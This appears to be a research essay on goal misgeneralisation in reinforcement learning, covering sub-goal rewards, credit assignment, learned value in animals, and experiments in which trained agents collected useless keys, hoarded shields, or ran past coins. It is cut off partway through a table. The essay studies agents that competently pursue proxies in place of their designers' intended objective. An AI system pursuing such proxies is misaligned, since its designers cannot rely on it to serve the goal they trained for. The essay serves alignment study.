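If the agent also gets a reward after every five correct choices, random play finds the first reward about once in 2⁵ = 32 attempts. If the agent can then replay those five choices, it only has to search for the next five. Learning the whole sequence of 20 choices takes about 4 × 32 = 128 attempts. More generally, splitting n choices into k equal stages reduces the search from 2ⁿ attempts to about k × 2ⁿᐟᵏ. Even a single extra reward at the halfway point would reduce the search from about a million attempts to about 2,000.

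*Computational Benefits of Intermediate Rewards for Goal-Reaching Policy Learning* (Zhai, Baek and colleagues, 2021) studies how rewarding sub-goals speeds up learning in a more general setting. The agent can reach each sub-goal only once per attempt, like picking up a key it cannot drop. In the paper's "single-path" setting, every route to the goal passes through all the sub-goals in a fixed order. In the "multi-path" setting, different routes pass through different sub-goals.

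Their analysis uses value iteration, which repeatedly updates each state's value from those of its neighbours. With a reward only at the goal, value spreads backwards one step per round. In one small grid, the start is eight steps from the goal, so the agent needs eight rounds before the values can guide its first move. Two rewarded sub-goals divide the route into stretches of at most three steps. Value spreads back from all the rewards at once, so three rounds are enough. In the single-path setting, the number of rounds falls from the length of the whole route to the length of its longest stretch, and the agent still takes the shortest path.

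A drop from eight to three is much smaller than a drop from a million to 128. Wies, Levine and Shashua (2022), in *Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks*, point out that the saving in the value iteration analysis is only linear in the number of sub-goals. Value iteration starts with a complete map of the environment, so the agent never has to find the goal by chance, but most agents have no such map. In experiments where agents had to explore, Zhai and colleagues trained 100 agents in a maze with locked doors, with and without rewards for picking up keys and opening doors. After 80 attempts, all 100 agents with the extra rewards reached the goal, compared with 10 of those without. After 160 attempts, 74 of the agents without the extra rewards reached it.

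Pursuing sub-goals becomes a drawback in the multi-path setting, where the agent tends to head for the nearest one even if it lies on a longer route. One maze had a 12-step route with few doors and a 24-step route with more. Each key or opened door was worth 2 points. When the goal was worth 10 points, all the agents ended up taking the 24-step route. When it was worth 1,000, their routes ended up close to 12 steps on average. Each step of delay multiplied the value of a reward by 0.9, so the detour took only about 2 points off the value of a 10-point goal, less than the extra doors and keys added, but about 225 points off a 1,000-point goal.

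Sub-goals are riskier when an agent can be rewarded for them repeatedly. In a simple version of Pac-Man, giving agents a point for each piece of food raised their win rate after 1,000 training games from 0.6% to 78%. When agents also received a point for every step they survived, they concentrated on dodging the ghost, neglected the food, and won only 12.9% of games even after 2,500 training games.

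### Nobody paid for the keys

These results don't automatically apply to the key-collecting agents, because dense rewards directly help an agent learn a sub-goal only when the sub-goal is itself rewarded. The designers rewarded the Pac-Man agents for dodging the ghost, which makes it a case of reward misspecification. In the maze game, the agent had to pick up a key before it could open a chest, but only the chest earned a reward.

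Koch, Langosco and their co-authors cite earlier work to support their point about density, but none of it shows that a denser sub-goal is easier to learn when the agent isn't rewarded for it. The 2022 version of their paper cites Singh and co-workers (2010), who noted that agents with limited experience often do better on the true reward when they train on a proxy reward, but those agents still received the proxy reward. The 2021 version cites *Gradient Starvation*, which is about how fast classifiers learn different features, not how often an agent is rewarded.

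Density can explain the key-collecting agent's behaviour only if something turns a reward for chests into a reason to pick up keys. The obvious candidate is a learned value function, which is useful to an agent because distant rewards are hard to predict.

### Why near events are easier to predict

Suppose an agent can start down either of two corridors. The first gives it a 50% chance of finding a key, and the second gives it a 70% chance. The agent needs a key to open a chest, and even with one it succeeds only 30% of the time, because it may get lost or run out of time. Choosing the second corridor therefore raises its chance of finding a key from 50% to 70%, but its chance of opening a chest only from 15% to 21%.

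The agent has to detect this difference amid random variation. For the difference to be twice its standard error, the agent needs about 46 tries of each corridor if it counts keys and about 326 if it counts chests. Counting chests takes more tries because everything that happens between the key and the chest dilutes the effect of the first choice and adds noise. The key pickup also happens soon after the choice and shows up on the screen at once, so the agent has fewer earlier actions to consider as its cause.

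Temporal credit assignment is the problem of working out which actions deserve credit for a later reward. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) treats delay and sparsity as separate obstacles, and a task can have either one without the other. When reward comes long after the action that earned it, the action's influence appears weak. When reward is zero almost everywhere, the agent can learn little from most of its experience about whether its predictions are right.

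There are two basic ways to estimate the value of a state, and delay causes trouble for both. The Monte Carlo method waits until the end of the attempt and adds up the reward. Its estimates are right on average but vary a lot, because, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains, each one sums random rewards over the entire attempt. Temporal-difference learning updates the estimate after every step instead:

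V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

Here s′ is the next state, r is the reward on the way there, and α sets the size of the correction. The target depends on only one reward and one move, so it varies much less. But it also contains V(s′), the agent's own estimate, which may be wrong.

Those errors disappear slowly when the delay is long. In *RUDDER*, Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues (2018) proved that the number of updates temporal-difference learning needs to correct them can grow exponentially with the length of the delay. For Monte Carlo learning, the number of states that a delayed reward affects can also grow exponentially. *Sequence Compression Speeds Up Credit Assignment in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that some of the error never goes away if the network that estimates values is too small. This is probably the clearest way that low capacity makes a distant objective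 harder to learn. Larger networks have not solved the wider problem, and *Visual Causal-chain Bookmarking* (2026) still describes the weak, noisy signal from late rewards as a long-standing obstacle.

In some tasks the final result is practically unpredictable without the intermediate ones. Wies and colleagues give an example in which a network sees a string of bits and must say whether the number of 1s in a hidden half of them is odd or even. Changing any one of the hidden bits reverses the answer, so a network that has identified most of them, but not all, does no better than guessing. Learning this from final answers alone is known to be inefficient for gradient-based methods. Each step becomes easy if training also supplies the answer for each pair of hidden bits, each pair of pairs, and so on. Wies and colleagues proved that, with these intermediate answers, a simple recurrent network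 can learn the task in a number of updates that grows only polynomially with the length of the string.

The example also shows that an intermediate result can be indispensable for learning and still be useless as a proxy. The answer for the first pair helps a great deal in learning the task, but on its own it does not predict the final answer. A system that produced only that answer would score at chance, so training would continue to change it. Keys are a better candidate for a proxy because they are both useful for learning and closely tied to reward.

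Arjona-Medina and colleagues proposed to deal with delayed reward by redistributing it across the steps of an attempt. Their method trains a network to predict the attempt's total reward, then rewards the agent at each step by the change in that prediction. They proved that this leaves the best policies the same. In the example of the two corridors, an agent in the first one starts with a 15% chance of opening a chest. Finding a key raises the chance to 30%, so the agent would receive 0.15 for picking up the key and the remaining 0.7 for opening the chest. It would receive nothing for a spare key that could never open anything, because picking it up would not change the prediction. Accurate credit assignment would therefore give an agent a reason to fetch the keys it can use, but the agents in the maze game collected the useless ones as well.

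## How does a means come to be pursued as an end?

Most trained agents rely on estimates or habits they formed earlier, which can persist after the circumstances that made them right have changed. Such an agent may keep fetching keys when there is nothing left for them to open, whereas an agent that worked out the consequences of every move would stop.

An agent can come to pursue a step towards a reward for its own sake in two ways. It can learn to value whatever has regularly come before the reward. Or an outer process such as evolution can select what the agent finds rewarding in the first place, and favour a stand-in because agents with that stand-in do better. Removing the final reward helps to tell these apart. If the agent goes on learning, learned value should fade, but a built-in reward should continue to motivate it.

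### How value spreads to earlier steps

Suppose an agent that uses temporal-difference learning picks up a key, walks along a corridor, reaches a chest and opens it for a reward of 1. The discount factor γ is 0.9, all values start at zero, and each update sets a state's value to the next reward plus γ times the value of the next state.

On the first attempt, only the value of standing at the chest changes. It becomes 1 because a reward of 1 follows. On the second attempt, the corridor leads to a state worth 1, so its value becomes 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. On the third, holding the key leads to a state worth 0.9, so its value becomes 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, even though the game has given no reward for the key.

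Value estimates can train the agent to pick up keys. Langosco and colleagues used an actor-critic method, in which a critic estimates values and an actor chooses actions. In the simplest version, an action becomes more likely if r + γV(s′) − V(s) is positive and less likely if it is negative. Suppose the agent comes to a fork where one branch leads to the key and the other leads nowhere, and it takes each branch half the time. If γ is 0.9 and the next state on the key branch has a value of 0.81, that branch is worth 0.9 × 0.81, or about 0.73, and the fork is worth half of that. Taking the key branch then scores about +0.36 and taking the other about −0.36. Training therefore makes the move towards the key more likely, even though both moves earn a reward of zero.

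The agent has made no mistake so far, because the key does lead to a chest with something in it. Suppose someone then empties the chests. The table shows the three values if the agent keeps following the same route and each correction moves a value halfway to its target.

| Empty chests opened | Holding the key | In the corridor | At the chest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.81 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
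| 2 | 0.81 | 0.68 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.71 | 0.45 | 0.13 |
| 4 | 0.56 | 0.28 | 0.06 |
| 5 | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.03 |

The first empty chest halves the value of standing at the chest but does not change the key's value. After five empty chests, the chest has lost 97% of its value and the key has lost half. The correction moves back one step per attempt, along the same path as the original value, so the step furthest from the reward stays overvalued longest.

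All of this assumes the agent is still learning. If its weights are fixed at deployment, it stays in the top row of the table however many empty chests it opens. The agents in the maze game had finished training before their test, so collecting useless keys could not have changed them.

Stale values alone don't explain why those agents collected spare keys, because a perfect critic would give a spare key no extra value. But a neural network estimates values from features of its observations instead of storing a separate value for every state. In mazes where keys were scarce, one more key nearly always meant more reward later. A critic that had learned to assign higher value to having more keys would have made few errors in training, then overvalued every spare key in the test. This explanation is a hypothesis. Langosco and colleagues say only that the agent may have learned to collect keys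 because key pickups are less sparse than opened chests.

In the coin game, the critic valued the end of the level much more highly than anywhere else, with no discernible difference when the coin was absent. The value had become attached to the place where the reward used to be. When the researchers made the end wall permeable, the critic's estimate peaked just in front of the wall, but the agent went through it and kept moving right. The actor therefore hadn't simply learned to go wherever the critic's estimate was highest. Learned value can explain how a proxy gets into training, but it is an unreliable guide to the proxy that the finished policy pursues.

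An agent that plans is less exposed to stale values. Imagine a maze with two turns, where going left leads to boxes worth 0 and 4 and going right leads to boxes worth 2 and 3. An experienced agent goes left and takes the box worth 4. Someone then places the agent directly in that box, where it finds that the box is now worth only 1. If the agent has a map of the maze, it can recalculate and go right for the 3 on its next run, because it values the left turn only as a means to the box. If it has only a stored value for each turn, it will go left again, because being placed in the box did not change the stored value of going left.

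### Animals that work for a signal

Psychologists studied learned value in animals long before anyone built these agents. A primary reinforcer, such as food for a hungry rat, is rewarding without any training. A secondary reinforcer, such as a light, starts out neutral and becomes rewarding because it regularly comes before a primary one. According to Singh, Lewis and colleagues in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (2010), a secondary reinforcer loses its power unless the animal often experiences the two together again, as we would expect from the table for a learner that keeps learning.

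The same paper contrasts this with curiosity. Hungry rats will sometimes explore an unfamiliar space before they eat, and exploring stays appealing without further pairing with food. Children explore soon after birth, before they have had much chance to learn that exploring brings rewards. Singh and colleagues therefore treat curiosity as a built-in reward that evolution selected rather than a learned one.

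An animal that works for a signal may want it for its own sake or only for what it predicts. A rat that presses a lever to see a light, for example, may just be expecting food. *On the origin of the reward function* (Rigoli, 2025) describes an experiment by Parkinson and colleagues that distinguishes the two explanations. Rats first learned that a visual cue came before sugar water. The experimenters then paired the sugar water with lithium chloride, which made the rats ill and put them off it. The rats could then press a lever that produced only the cue. They pressed it, though they would have had no reason to if they had valued the cue only as a sign of sugar water.

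Rigoli's explanation is that the cue had acquired *cached value*, a stored value that the animal doesn't recalculate from what the cue leads to, so the rat treated the cue as an end when it later chose what to do. The experiment is the clearest animal evidence that a single learner can turn a means into an end, and a second research group later obtained supporting results.

A signal further from the food may depend even less on the food's value. In an experiment by Rescorla, also described by Rigoli, animals learned that a visual cue preceded food, and then, in a second stage without food, that a tone preceded the cue. After the experimenters devalued the food, the animals stopped showing the trained response to the cue but still showed it to the tone. As in the table, the earlier step lost its value more slowly. The experiment measured how animals responded to the tone, but nobody has yet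 tested whether they would *work* for such a tone after the food has lost its appeal.

Long training seems to have a similar effect on actions. In the early 1980s, the psychologist Adams trained some rats for 100 rewarded lever presses and others for 500. He then made the food unattractive, again with lithium chloride, and let them press a lever that delivered nothing. The rats with less training pressed much less than before, but the others pressed almost as much. Their pressing had become a habit that no longer depended on wanting the food. Rigoli suggests that long training may also make learned rewards harder to devalue, but this too is untested.

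A more famous set of cases is weaker evidence for learned value than it first appears. Keller and Marian Breland trained more than 6,000 animals of 38 species, mostly for shows and advertising. *The Misbehavior of Organisms* (Breland and Breland, 1961) describes a raccoon that earned food by dropping coins into a metal box. It had trouble letting go of even one coin, and would rub it against the inside of the box, pull it out and clutch it for several seconds. When the trainers began to require two coins, the raccoon spent minutes rubbing them together and dipping them into the box, and the habit got worse even though it brought no food.

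Pigs that carried large wooden coins to a piggy bank did well for weeks or months. Then they began to drop the coins, push them along the ground with their snouts and toss them in the air. Eventually a pig took about ten minutes to move four coins about six feet, and one worked so slowly that it didn't get enough to eat. About a fifth of the chickens trained to knock plastic capsules off a slide started dragging them into the cage and pounding them on the floor.

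Breland and Breland attributed these animals' behaviour to instinct, rather than to the animals learning to value the tokens because they brought food. Raccoons wash their prey, pigs root for food, and chickens break open seed pods, and each species drifted towards its own way of getting food. Making the animals hungrier strengthened the behaviour. If learned value had been the whole cause, habits that delayed food ought to have weakened over time. Learning must have played some part, since the pigs had carried the coins neatly for weeks before they began to root at them. But the cases fit inherited tendencies better than learned value, and the animals may have inherited patterns of movement rather than rewards.

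Rigoli suggests that evolution produced learned ends because they save effort. A chess player can't calculate every line to the end of the game, and a hunter's problem is probably no simpler. Money leads to good things in most situations, so wanting money for itself is a workable shortcut for someone who can't trace what each coin will buy. The risk is that they will keep collecting coins after the coins have stopped being useful.

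### Selecting the reward itself

Singh and colleagues studied the other way in which a means can become an end. They asked which rewards an outer process should give a learning agent if it cares only about some final measure of success, which they call fitness. Their answer is a definition:

r\*_A = argmax over r_A in R_A of E_{E∼P(E)} E_{h∼⟨A(r_A),E⟩}[F(h)]

A is the agent, including its learning method, R_A is the set of reward functions it could have, and r_A is one of them. E is an environment drawn from a distribution P(E), and h is everything that happens in E during the agent's lifetime as it learns from r_A. F(h) is the fitness the agent achieves. The optimal reward r\*_A is the reward function in R_A that gives the highest average fitness.

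This involves two searches, one inside the other. In the inner search, the agent learns during its lifetime how to get reward in its environment. The outer search compares whole lifetimes and keeps the reward that produced the most fitness across all the environments. One candidate, the fitness-based reward, rewards the agent only for what counts as fitness. The outer search includes this candidate, so the best reward can't do worse than it. The question is whether any other candidate does better.

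The experiment takes place on a 6 × 6 grid divided into four rooms with gaps between them. Two of the four corners each hold a box, which gives six possible layouts. A closed box always contains food when food is available. When the agent opens a box, the box stays half-open for one step, and the agent must eat on that step or the food disappears. An open box closes again with a probability of 0.1 on each step. Each meal adds 1 to the agent's fitness and leaves the agent satisfied for one step.

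The researchers tested 54,000 reward functions, each assigning a number to every combination of the agent's hunger and the state of the boxes. For each function, they simulated agents that learned from scratch in randomly chosen layouts, and averaged the number of meals the agents ate. The rewards did not depend on where the boxes were, so each agent had to learn their locations. In one version, agents lived for 10,000 steps and food was available throughout. In the other, they lived for 20,000 steps and the boxes were empty for the first 10,000.

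These were the best rewards they found:

| Situation | Food throughout | Food in second half only |
|---|---|---|
| Just eaten, both boxes open | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Just eaten, one box open | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Hungry, one box half-open, the other open | 0.2 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, one box half-open, the other closed | 0.1 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, both boxes open | −0.01 | −0.05 |
| Hungry, one box open, the other closed | −0.05 | −0.05 |
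| Hungry, both boxes closed | −0.02 | −0.05 |

A box is half-open only just after the agent opens it, so the rows with a half-open box show the reward for opening one. When food was available throughout, this reward was positive. When food was available only in the second half, opening a box earned a smaller penalty than the −0.05 the agent received on most other steps, so it was still attractive by comparison. Opening a box did not itself add to fitness, but the outer search made it rewarding because agents that liked opening boxes ate more.

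The version with no food in the first half shows most clearly why rewarding box-opening helps. During that half, an agent with a fitness-based reward can't learn which actions are better, because every step leaves it equally hungry. When food appears at step 10,000, it still has to discover that opening boxes leads to a meal. An agent rewarded for opening boxes has already learned where they are and how to reach them, so it starts eating at nearly its full rate as soon as there is food.

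The reward for opening boxes also led to a better routine. An open box takes ten steps on average to close, and walking to the other box usually takes fewer. The agents with the best reward ran back and forth between the boxes and ate from both. Agents with the best fitness-based reward tended to wait beside one box until it closed.

For 10,000 steps, the successful agents opened boxes that had never contained anything. A learned value could not have caused this, because the agents had not yet had a meal to learn it from. Even if the food had never arrived, they would have had no reason to stop, because each opening reduced the usual penalty for a step from 0.05 to 0.01.

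The search also rejected reward functions that made boxes too attractive. Some of these led agents to keep both boxes open even more of the time, but those agents didn't stop to eat. The best reward functions gave much more reward for eating than for opening boxes, as the table shows.

An earlier experiment is closer to the case of a sub-goal. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, put food in one corner of the grid and water in another. Only eating counted towards fitness, but an agent couldn't eat while it was thirsty, so drinking was purely a means. Of 3,240 reward functions, all those that beat the best fitness-based reward penalised thirst in itself. The best extra penalty for thirst was small, about 0.04 on a scale from −1 to 1, and performance fell quickly when the penalty was larger or smaller. When the reward for not being thirsty was too high, the agents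 drank often and ate too little.

### Why a proxy can do better than the real measure

Agents can eat more when they are also rewarded for things other than eating. Singh and colleagues argue that these extra rewards make up for an agent's limitations. An agent with unlimited time, a complete view of its surroundings and a learning method that always converges on the best policy would need only a reward for eating. In the boxes world, the main limitation was the agents' short life.

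Another of their experiments, from the 2010 paper, gave the agent a faulty model of the world instead. The agent was bird-like and lived on a 3 × 3 grid with three dead-end corridors and a worm at the end of one of them. It couldn't see the worm from a distance. Each time it ate the worm, a new one appeared at the end of one of the other two corridors. The agent learned the model and planned with it, but the model was built on the assumption that only the agent's current observation mattered. As a result, the model predicted food in places where the agent had eaten before.

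The researchers compared agents over lifetimes of 10,000 steps. Agents rewarded only for eating got stuck and ate an average of 1.1 worms, while agents that moved at random ate about 60. The best reward gave a weight of 0.147 to eating and 0.989 to doing things the agent hadn't done recently. The novelty term was 1 − 1/c, where c is the number of steps since the agent last took the same action in the same place. An action last taken two steps ago scored 0.5, and one last taken a hundred steps ago scored 0.99. Agents with this reward ate about 409 worms, although their model of the world was just as wrong.

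More planning wouldn't have helped the stuck agents reach the worms, because they were already following the best plan they could find with their model. A preference for novelty led them to the worms even though the model was still wrong. Designers sometimes add *shaping* rewards, which speed up learning but leave the best policy unchanged. Singh and colleagues point out that these are equivalent to giving the agent different initial estimates, so their effect wears off as the agent learns. The forager needed a reward that permanently changed what it was trying to do.

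The economists Samuelson and Swinkels had reached a similar conclusion about human preferences in 2006, in a passage that Singh and colleagues quote. They argued that someone who fully understood how the world works would have the most descendants by wanting as many as possible. Without such understanding, there is "evolutionary value in placing utility on intermediate actions" such as eating and having sex.

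This gives good support to one part of Langosco and colleagues' argument, that a process that selects purely for results can produce an agent that has other goals. The selection may favour the proxy because it works better. The experiments are weaker evidence about what happens after a distribution shift, since the outer search scored each reward on the same kinds of environments in which the agents had to succeed. The outer search could also choose rewards freely, whereas in the maze game the reward was always for opening chests. If the agents there came to value keys, they must have learned to during training.

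### Food, love and friendship

Langosco and colleagues use humans as their main illustration. Natural selection favours genes that leave more copies of themselves, yet people tend to care more about food or love than about having as many descendants as possible. Friendship is another example. Allies would have helped our ancestors survive and raise children, but people don't usually choose friends with that in mind.

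Most of these rewards were selected by evolution. Babies like sweet food without having learned that eating it helps them reproduce. Rigoli lists food, water and sexual partners among the rewards that are innate in nearly everyone, and cites evidence that very young children in every culture studied seek bonds with adults. People have to learn the value of other rewards, such as money and school grades. Particular tastes can be both innate and learned, as when an inborn liking for sweetness becomes a fondness for one brand of biscuit.

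Singh and colleagues describe these rewards as lying along a continuum. Sex is more directly connected to reproduction than childhood play is, but both only predict reproductive success, and how well they do so depends on the environment. Sugar and fat were scarce for most of human history, so a strong liking for them helped people get enough energy. Shops now sell both cheaply all year round, but the liking remains. Animals, too, will eagerly eat tasty food that meets no bodily need. A modern diet is therefore a distinguishing situation, where eating what tastes best and eating what the body needs require different choices. It resembles a maze full of spare keys, except that the appetite is innate.

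Diet is a better example of a proxy for health than for reproductive fitness, because the illnesses that come from overeating often appear after people have had their children and so may do little to reduce the number of descendants. Contraception is a clearer example of a proxy separating from fitness, since it lets people have sex and lasting relationships without having children, and many choose to do so. People knew how reproduction worked long before modern contraceptives existed, so they make this choice because they want something other than what selection favoured, not because they misunderstand it.

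On the other hand, there are more than eight billion people, so judged by numbers alone, human proxies seem to have served fitness extremely well. That is a fair reply to the claim that selected proxies always fail, but it doesn't show that they will keep working. The population grew mostly while the proxies and fitness were still correlated, and in many rich countries people now have too few children to replace themselves.

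### Is training a neural network like evolution?

The alignment researcher Quintin Pope and others object that evolution is the wrong comparison. Evolution shaped human goals indirectly, by selecting genes that build reward circuits and an ability to learn. Each person's goals then develop over a lifetime of experience. Gradient training directly adjusts the weights that determine what an agent does. On this view, training an agent is more like a person's lifetime of learning than like the evolution of a species. Pope pictures the result as a collection of context-bound drives.

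Pope also denies that modern appetites are an example of misgeneralisation. An agent that misgeneralises has trained in one environment and then acts in another, but people today did not form their goals in a prehistoric environment and then move to a modern one. People who want ice cream have eaten it and enjoyed it, so their training and their behaviour belong to the same environment. In the terms of Singh and colleagues, these people do well by their own reward, but that reward does not match fitness. This is closer to reward misspecification than to an objective that failed to carry over from training.

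A related objection is that evolution is a much cruder process than gradient training. Evolution acts on how many offspring an organism leaves, which is very weak evidence of which desires helped, while gradient training can correct every weight in a network after each batch of experience. Early humans also had no concept of genetic fitness, so selection could not attach a desire to that concept. A system trained on human writing does have concepts for many of the things its designers want.

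Because of these differences, evolution is a poor guide to how often trained agents will learn proxies. It still shows that selecting for an outcome need not produce a system that has that outcome as its goal. Gradient training can fail in the same way, because it has no error to correct when a proxy always agrees with the true objective in training, however precisely it adjusts the weights. Having the right concept doesn't remove the problem either. People have understood reproductive fitness for over a century, and few have made it their goal.

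If Pope is right that training an agent is more like an animal's lifetime learning than like evolution, the more relevant evidence is the rat that works for a cue even after it no longer wants the sugar water. Its behaviour shows a means becoming an end within one learner. The evidence from animals is also somewhat reassuring, because learned rewards usually fade if the animal goes on learning without the primary reward. Designers lose that protection when they fix an agent's weights before deploying it.

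Evolution is a closer comparison for agents that continue to learn after training. If a trained system adapts to each new situation by some internal standard of success, then gradient training is the outer search that selects that standard. The boxes experiment suggests that a limited learner of this kind might do best with sub-goals built into its standard. But Singh and colleagues searched by trying thousands of simple reward functions one after another, and gradient training might select a different kind of standard.

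## What have experiments with game-playing agents found?

Researchers have repeatedly trained agents that stayed competent in a new version of a game but pursued something other than the reward. In most of these games, the agent pursued something that had accompanied the reward in training, such as a place or a colour. There is less evidence about sub-goals. The main examples are an agent that collected keys it couldn't use and one that kept gathering shields after the danger had passed.

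### Keys and chests

Matthew Barnett proposed the keys-and-chests game in 2019 as an analogy with human appetites. In training, keys would be rare and chests common. An agent that went from key to key would keep running into chests on the way, so it would have little reason to look for chests. Barnett expected such an agent to waste time on keys once they became plentiful.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* uses mazes with 3 keys and 10 chests and mazes with 10 keys and 3 chests. The value of a key is easy to work out in these mazes. Opening a chest uses up a key, so an agent can open at most min(K, C) chests in a maze with K keys and C chests.

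| | 3 keys, 10 chests | 10 keys, 3 chests |
|---|---|---|
| Most chests the agent can open | 3 | 3 |
| Keys that can earn a reward | 3 | 3 |
| Keys that earn nothing | 0 | 7 |

When keys are scarce, an agent can do well without ever looking for a chest. Suppose its route between keys happens to cross each chest with probability ½, and the order in which it meets keys and chests doesn't matter. In training, with three keys and ten chests, it crosses at least three chests about 95% of the time and opens 2.93 on average, or 98% of the maximum. In the test, with only three chests, it opens 1.5 on average, or half the maximum.

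Training doesn't rule out better rules either. An agent that repeatedly went to the nearest key and then to the nearest chest would open three chests in both mazes.

When Koch and colleagues tested their agent in mazes with surplus keys, it fetched keys it couldn't use and sometimes went after keys it already had. The game displays the agent's inventory in the top right corner of the screen, and the agent occasionally spent the rest of an episode trying to reach the keys shown there while chests remained closed. This behaviour fits an objective of heading for anything that looks like a key better than one of holding keys, which would give the agent no reason to chase its own inventory. Heading for anything that looked like a key probably did little harm in training, where the agent could soon use each key on a chest and would rarely have had many on display.

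The agent may instead have learned to collect all the keys and then open all the chests. That plan also works in training. In the test it wastes time, but an agent with enough time would still open every chest. With a discount factor of 0.999 per step, a 200-step detour would reduce the discounted value of later chests by about 18%, because 0.999²⁰⁰ is about 0.82.

An appendix to the 2022 version of the paper reports that the agent earned much less reward in the test mazes than in the training mazes. If it could open about the same number of chests in both kinds of maze, it must have left some closed in the test mazes. It may have been chasing the displayed keys, or it may have planned to open the chests last and run out of time.

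Testing the agent without a time limit would help to decide between the two descriptions. Barnett had also suggested comparing the trained agent with two hand-written agents, one that collected keys as efficiently as possible and another that opened chests, but Koch and colleagues relied on watching the agent instead. Under either description, the agent went out of its way for keys that could earn nothing, so this is still objective misgeneralisation. It is uncertain how far the agent was still pursuing chests.

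### Shields after the monsters have gone

The game with apples, shields and monsters, which Shah and colleagues call Monster Gridworld, allows a similar count. The 14 × 14 grid starts with five of each. Each shield can destroy one monster, so five shields are enough, and any more are as useless as spare keys.

The researchers trained agents on episodes of 25, 100 or 200 steps, using ten random seeds for each length, and tested them on 200-step episodes. They left out the best and worst seed for each length, so a single odd run can't explain the results. The agents trained on 25-step episodes kept gathering shields and so collected fewer apples. Those trained on 100 steps behaved almost exactly like those trained on 200. Once the monsters had gone, they picked up shields at about the same rate as an agent that moved at random.

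The 25-step agents gathered more shields and fewer apples than the 200-step agents, but they still gathered apples, so they had not completely replaced one objective with another. Shah and colleagues describe a spectrum of objectives that fit the short episodes, from always preferring shields to preferring them only while monsters are present, and place the learned objective somewhere in the middle. The agents also had some evidence against the proxy during training, because only apples earned points.

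*Reinforcement Learning Goal Misgeneralization*, an online essay, lists several objectives that might do about equally well in the short episodes. An agent could collect shields and apples indiscriminately, collect shields only while there are monsters, or collect exactly five shields and then switch to apples. The essay suggests that training is more likely to produce simple objectives because they leave more of the network's parameters free to vary. With three parameters, fixing one leaves a surface of solutions, while fixing two leaves only a line, and a search is more likely to land on the surface. This is an intuition, not an experimental result, and it doesn't explain why the agent learned an objective between the simple rule and the intended one.

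### A coin, a corner and a colour

In the game CoinRun, the agent has to get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin at the far right of the level. When Koch and colleagues put the coin in random places the agent could reach, the agent sometimes ran into it but often missed it and carried on to the end of the level.

The number of coins an agent collects can hide this failure. In a replication, *CoinRun* (2023), an agent with standard training got the coin in 59.13% of the test levels, only slightly more than a baseline agent's 55.50%. In a more direct comparison, Shah and colleagues found that their own CoinRun agent earned almost the same reward with an invisible coin as with a visible one, so it was probably hitting most of its coins by accident.

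Koch and colleagues also trained agents with the coin in a random place 2%, 3%, 6% or 11% of the time. Even at 2%, agents skipped the coin and ran to the end only about a third as often as before. If an agent that just runs right hits a randomly placed coin 55% of the time, it misses the reward in 45% of that 2%, or 0.9% of training levels. Training can therefore weaken a proxy even when following it loses less than 1% of the reward, although how rare the exceptions can be depends on the training method. Agents trained with the coin placed randomly more often also died or got stuck more often in the test.

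The same researchers trained an agent in mazes where the cheese was always in the upper right corner. When they put the cheese elsewhere, the agent ignored it and went to the corner. The layout changed from maze to maze, so the agent had to find a route each time and couldn't have reached the corner by habitually pressing one button.

In the maze game with the yellow line, Langosco and colleagues placed the line at random during training, so their agent could not learn to rely on the line's location. When they then made the agent choose between a yellow gem and a red line, it took the gem 89% of the time over 102 trials. This counts as misgeneralisation only if the designers wanted an agent that seeks lines, and nothing in training indicated whether they did.

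Ramanauskas and Şimşek, whose retrained agents differed in their preferences, also found a more mundane possible cause of the 89%. The software shrinks each picture from 512 × 512 pixels to 64 × 64 before passing it to the network. This made the lines disappear about half the time, but the gems only about a fifth of the time. If an agent with no preference went for the visible object when it could see only one, and otherwise chose at random, it would take the gem about 65% of the time. Visibility could therefore explain only part of the preference. The preference also persisted in most agents after Ramanauskas and Şimşek redrew the objects to remove the difference in visibility.

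### One agent with two proxies

The CoinRun agent has an actor, which chooses its moves, and a critic, which estimates value. The two share most of their visual processing, so one might expect them to have learned the same proxy.

Langosco and colleagues first looked at which parts of the screen most affected the critic's estimate. The end wall had a large effect, while the coin, the enemies and the saws affected the estimate only occasionally. The researchers concluded that the critic seemed to rely more on the wall than on the coin, though the coin might still matter somewhat.

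In all 114 trials with the permeable wall, the actor went past the location the critic valued most and kept moving right. The critic had learned to assign high value to that location, while the actor had learned to move right.

In the training levels, moving right always brought the agent closer to the wall, so the actor's proxy of moving right agreed with the critic's proxy of getting closer to the wall. Updates that reinforced moving closer to the wall also reinforced moving right, so the critic could train the actor without giving it the same proxy. Someone who inspected only the critic would have expected the agent to stop at the wall.

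### Which of these are sub-goals?

The experiments all show agents pursuing proxies, but they don't all support the claim about sub-goals.

| Game | What the agent pursued | Connection with the true objective |
|---|---|---|
| Keys and chests | Keys | Sub-goal: the agent needs a key to open a chest |
| Monster Gridworld | Shields | Sub-goal: a shield prevents the loss of a point |
| CoinRun (actor) | Moving right | Borderline: it led to the coin in training |
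| CoinRun (critic) | The end wall | Correlate: the coin was next to it |
| Corner maze | The upper right corner | Correlate: the cheese was there |
| Colour maze | Yellow objects | Correlate: the goal was yellow |

Moving right is a borderline case because it helped the agent reach the coin in training. It stops helping once the agent has passed a coin in the middle of the level. By contrast, the agent still needs a key to open a chest in the test, and only the number of useful keys has changed.

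This makes the sub-goal cases harder to demonstrate. When the cheese is elsewhere, an agent that goes to the corner is clearly in the wrong place. But an agent that picks up a key may be preparing to open a chest, and an observer can rule that out only by counting the keys it already holds and the chests that remain. The experiments are therefore better evidence that agents learn correlates than that they come to pursue sub-goals for their own sake.

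### Agents against devices

Langosco and colleagues built four kinds of path on a 20 × 20 grid to try out their test for goal-directed behaviour, which compares the agent and device explanations of a path. The table shows how each kind should be classified under their definition.

| Kind of path | Construction | Reward | Intended verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training conditions | Shortest route to the usual goal square | High | Success |
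| Wrong objective | Shortest route to the usual square after the goal has moved | Low | Misgeneralisation, because an agent explains the path better |
| Lost skill | Random moves for 50 steps, unless the path meets a memorised route and follows it to the goal | Low | Loss of competence, because a device explains the path better |
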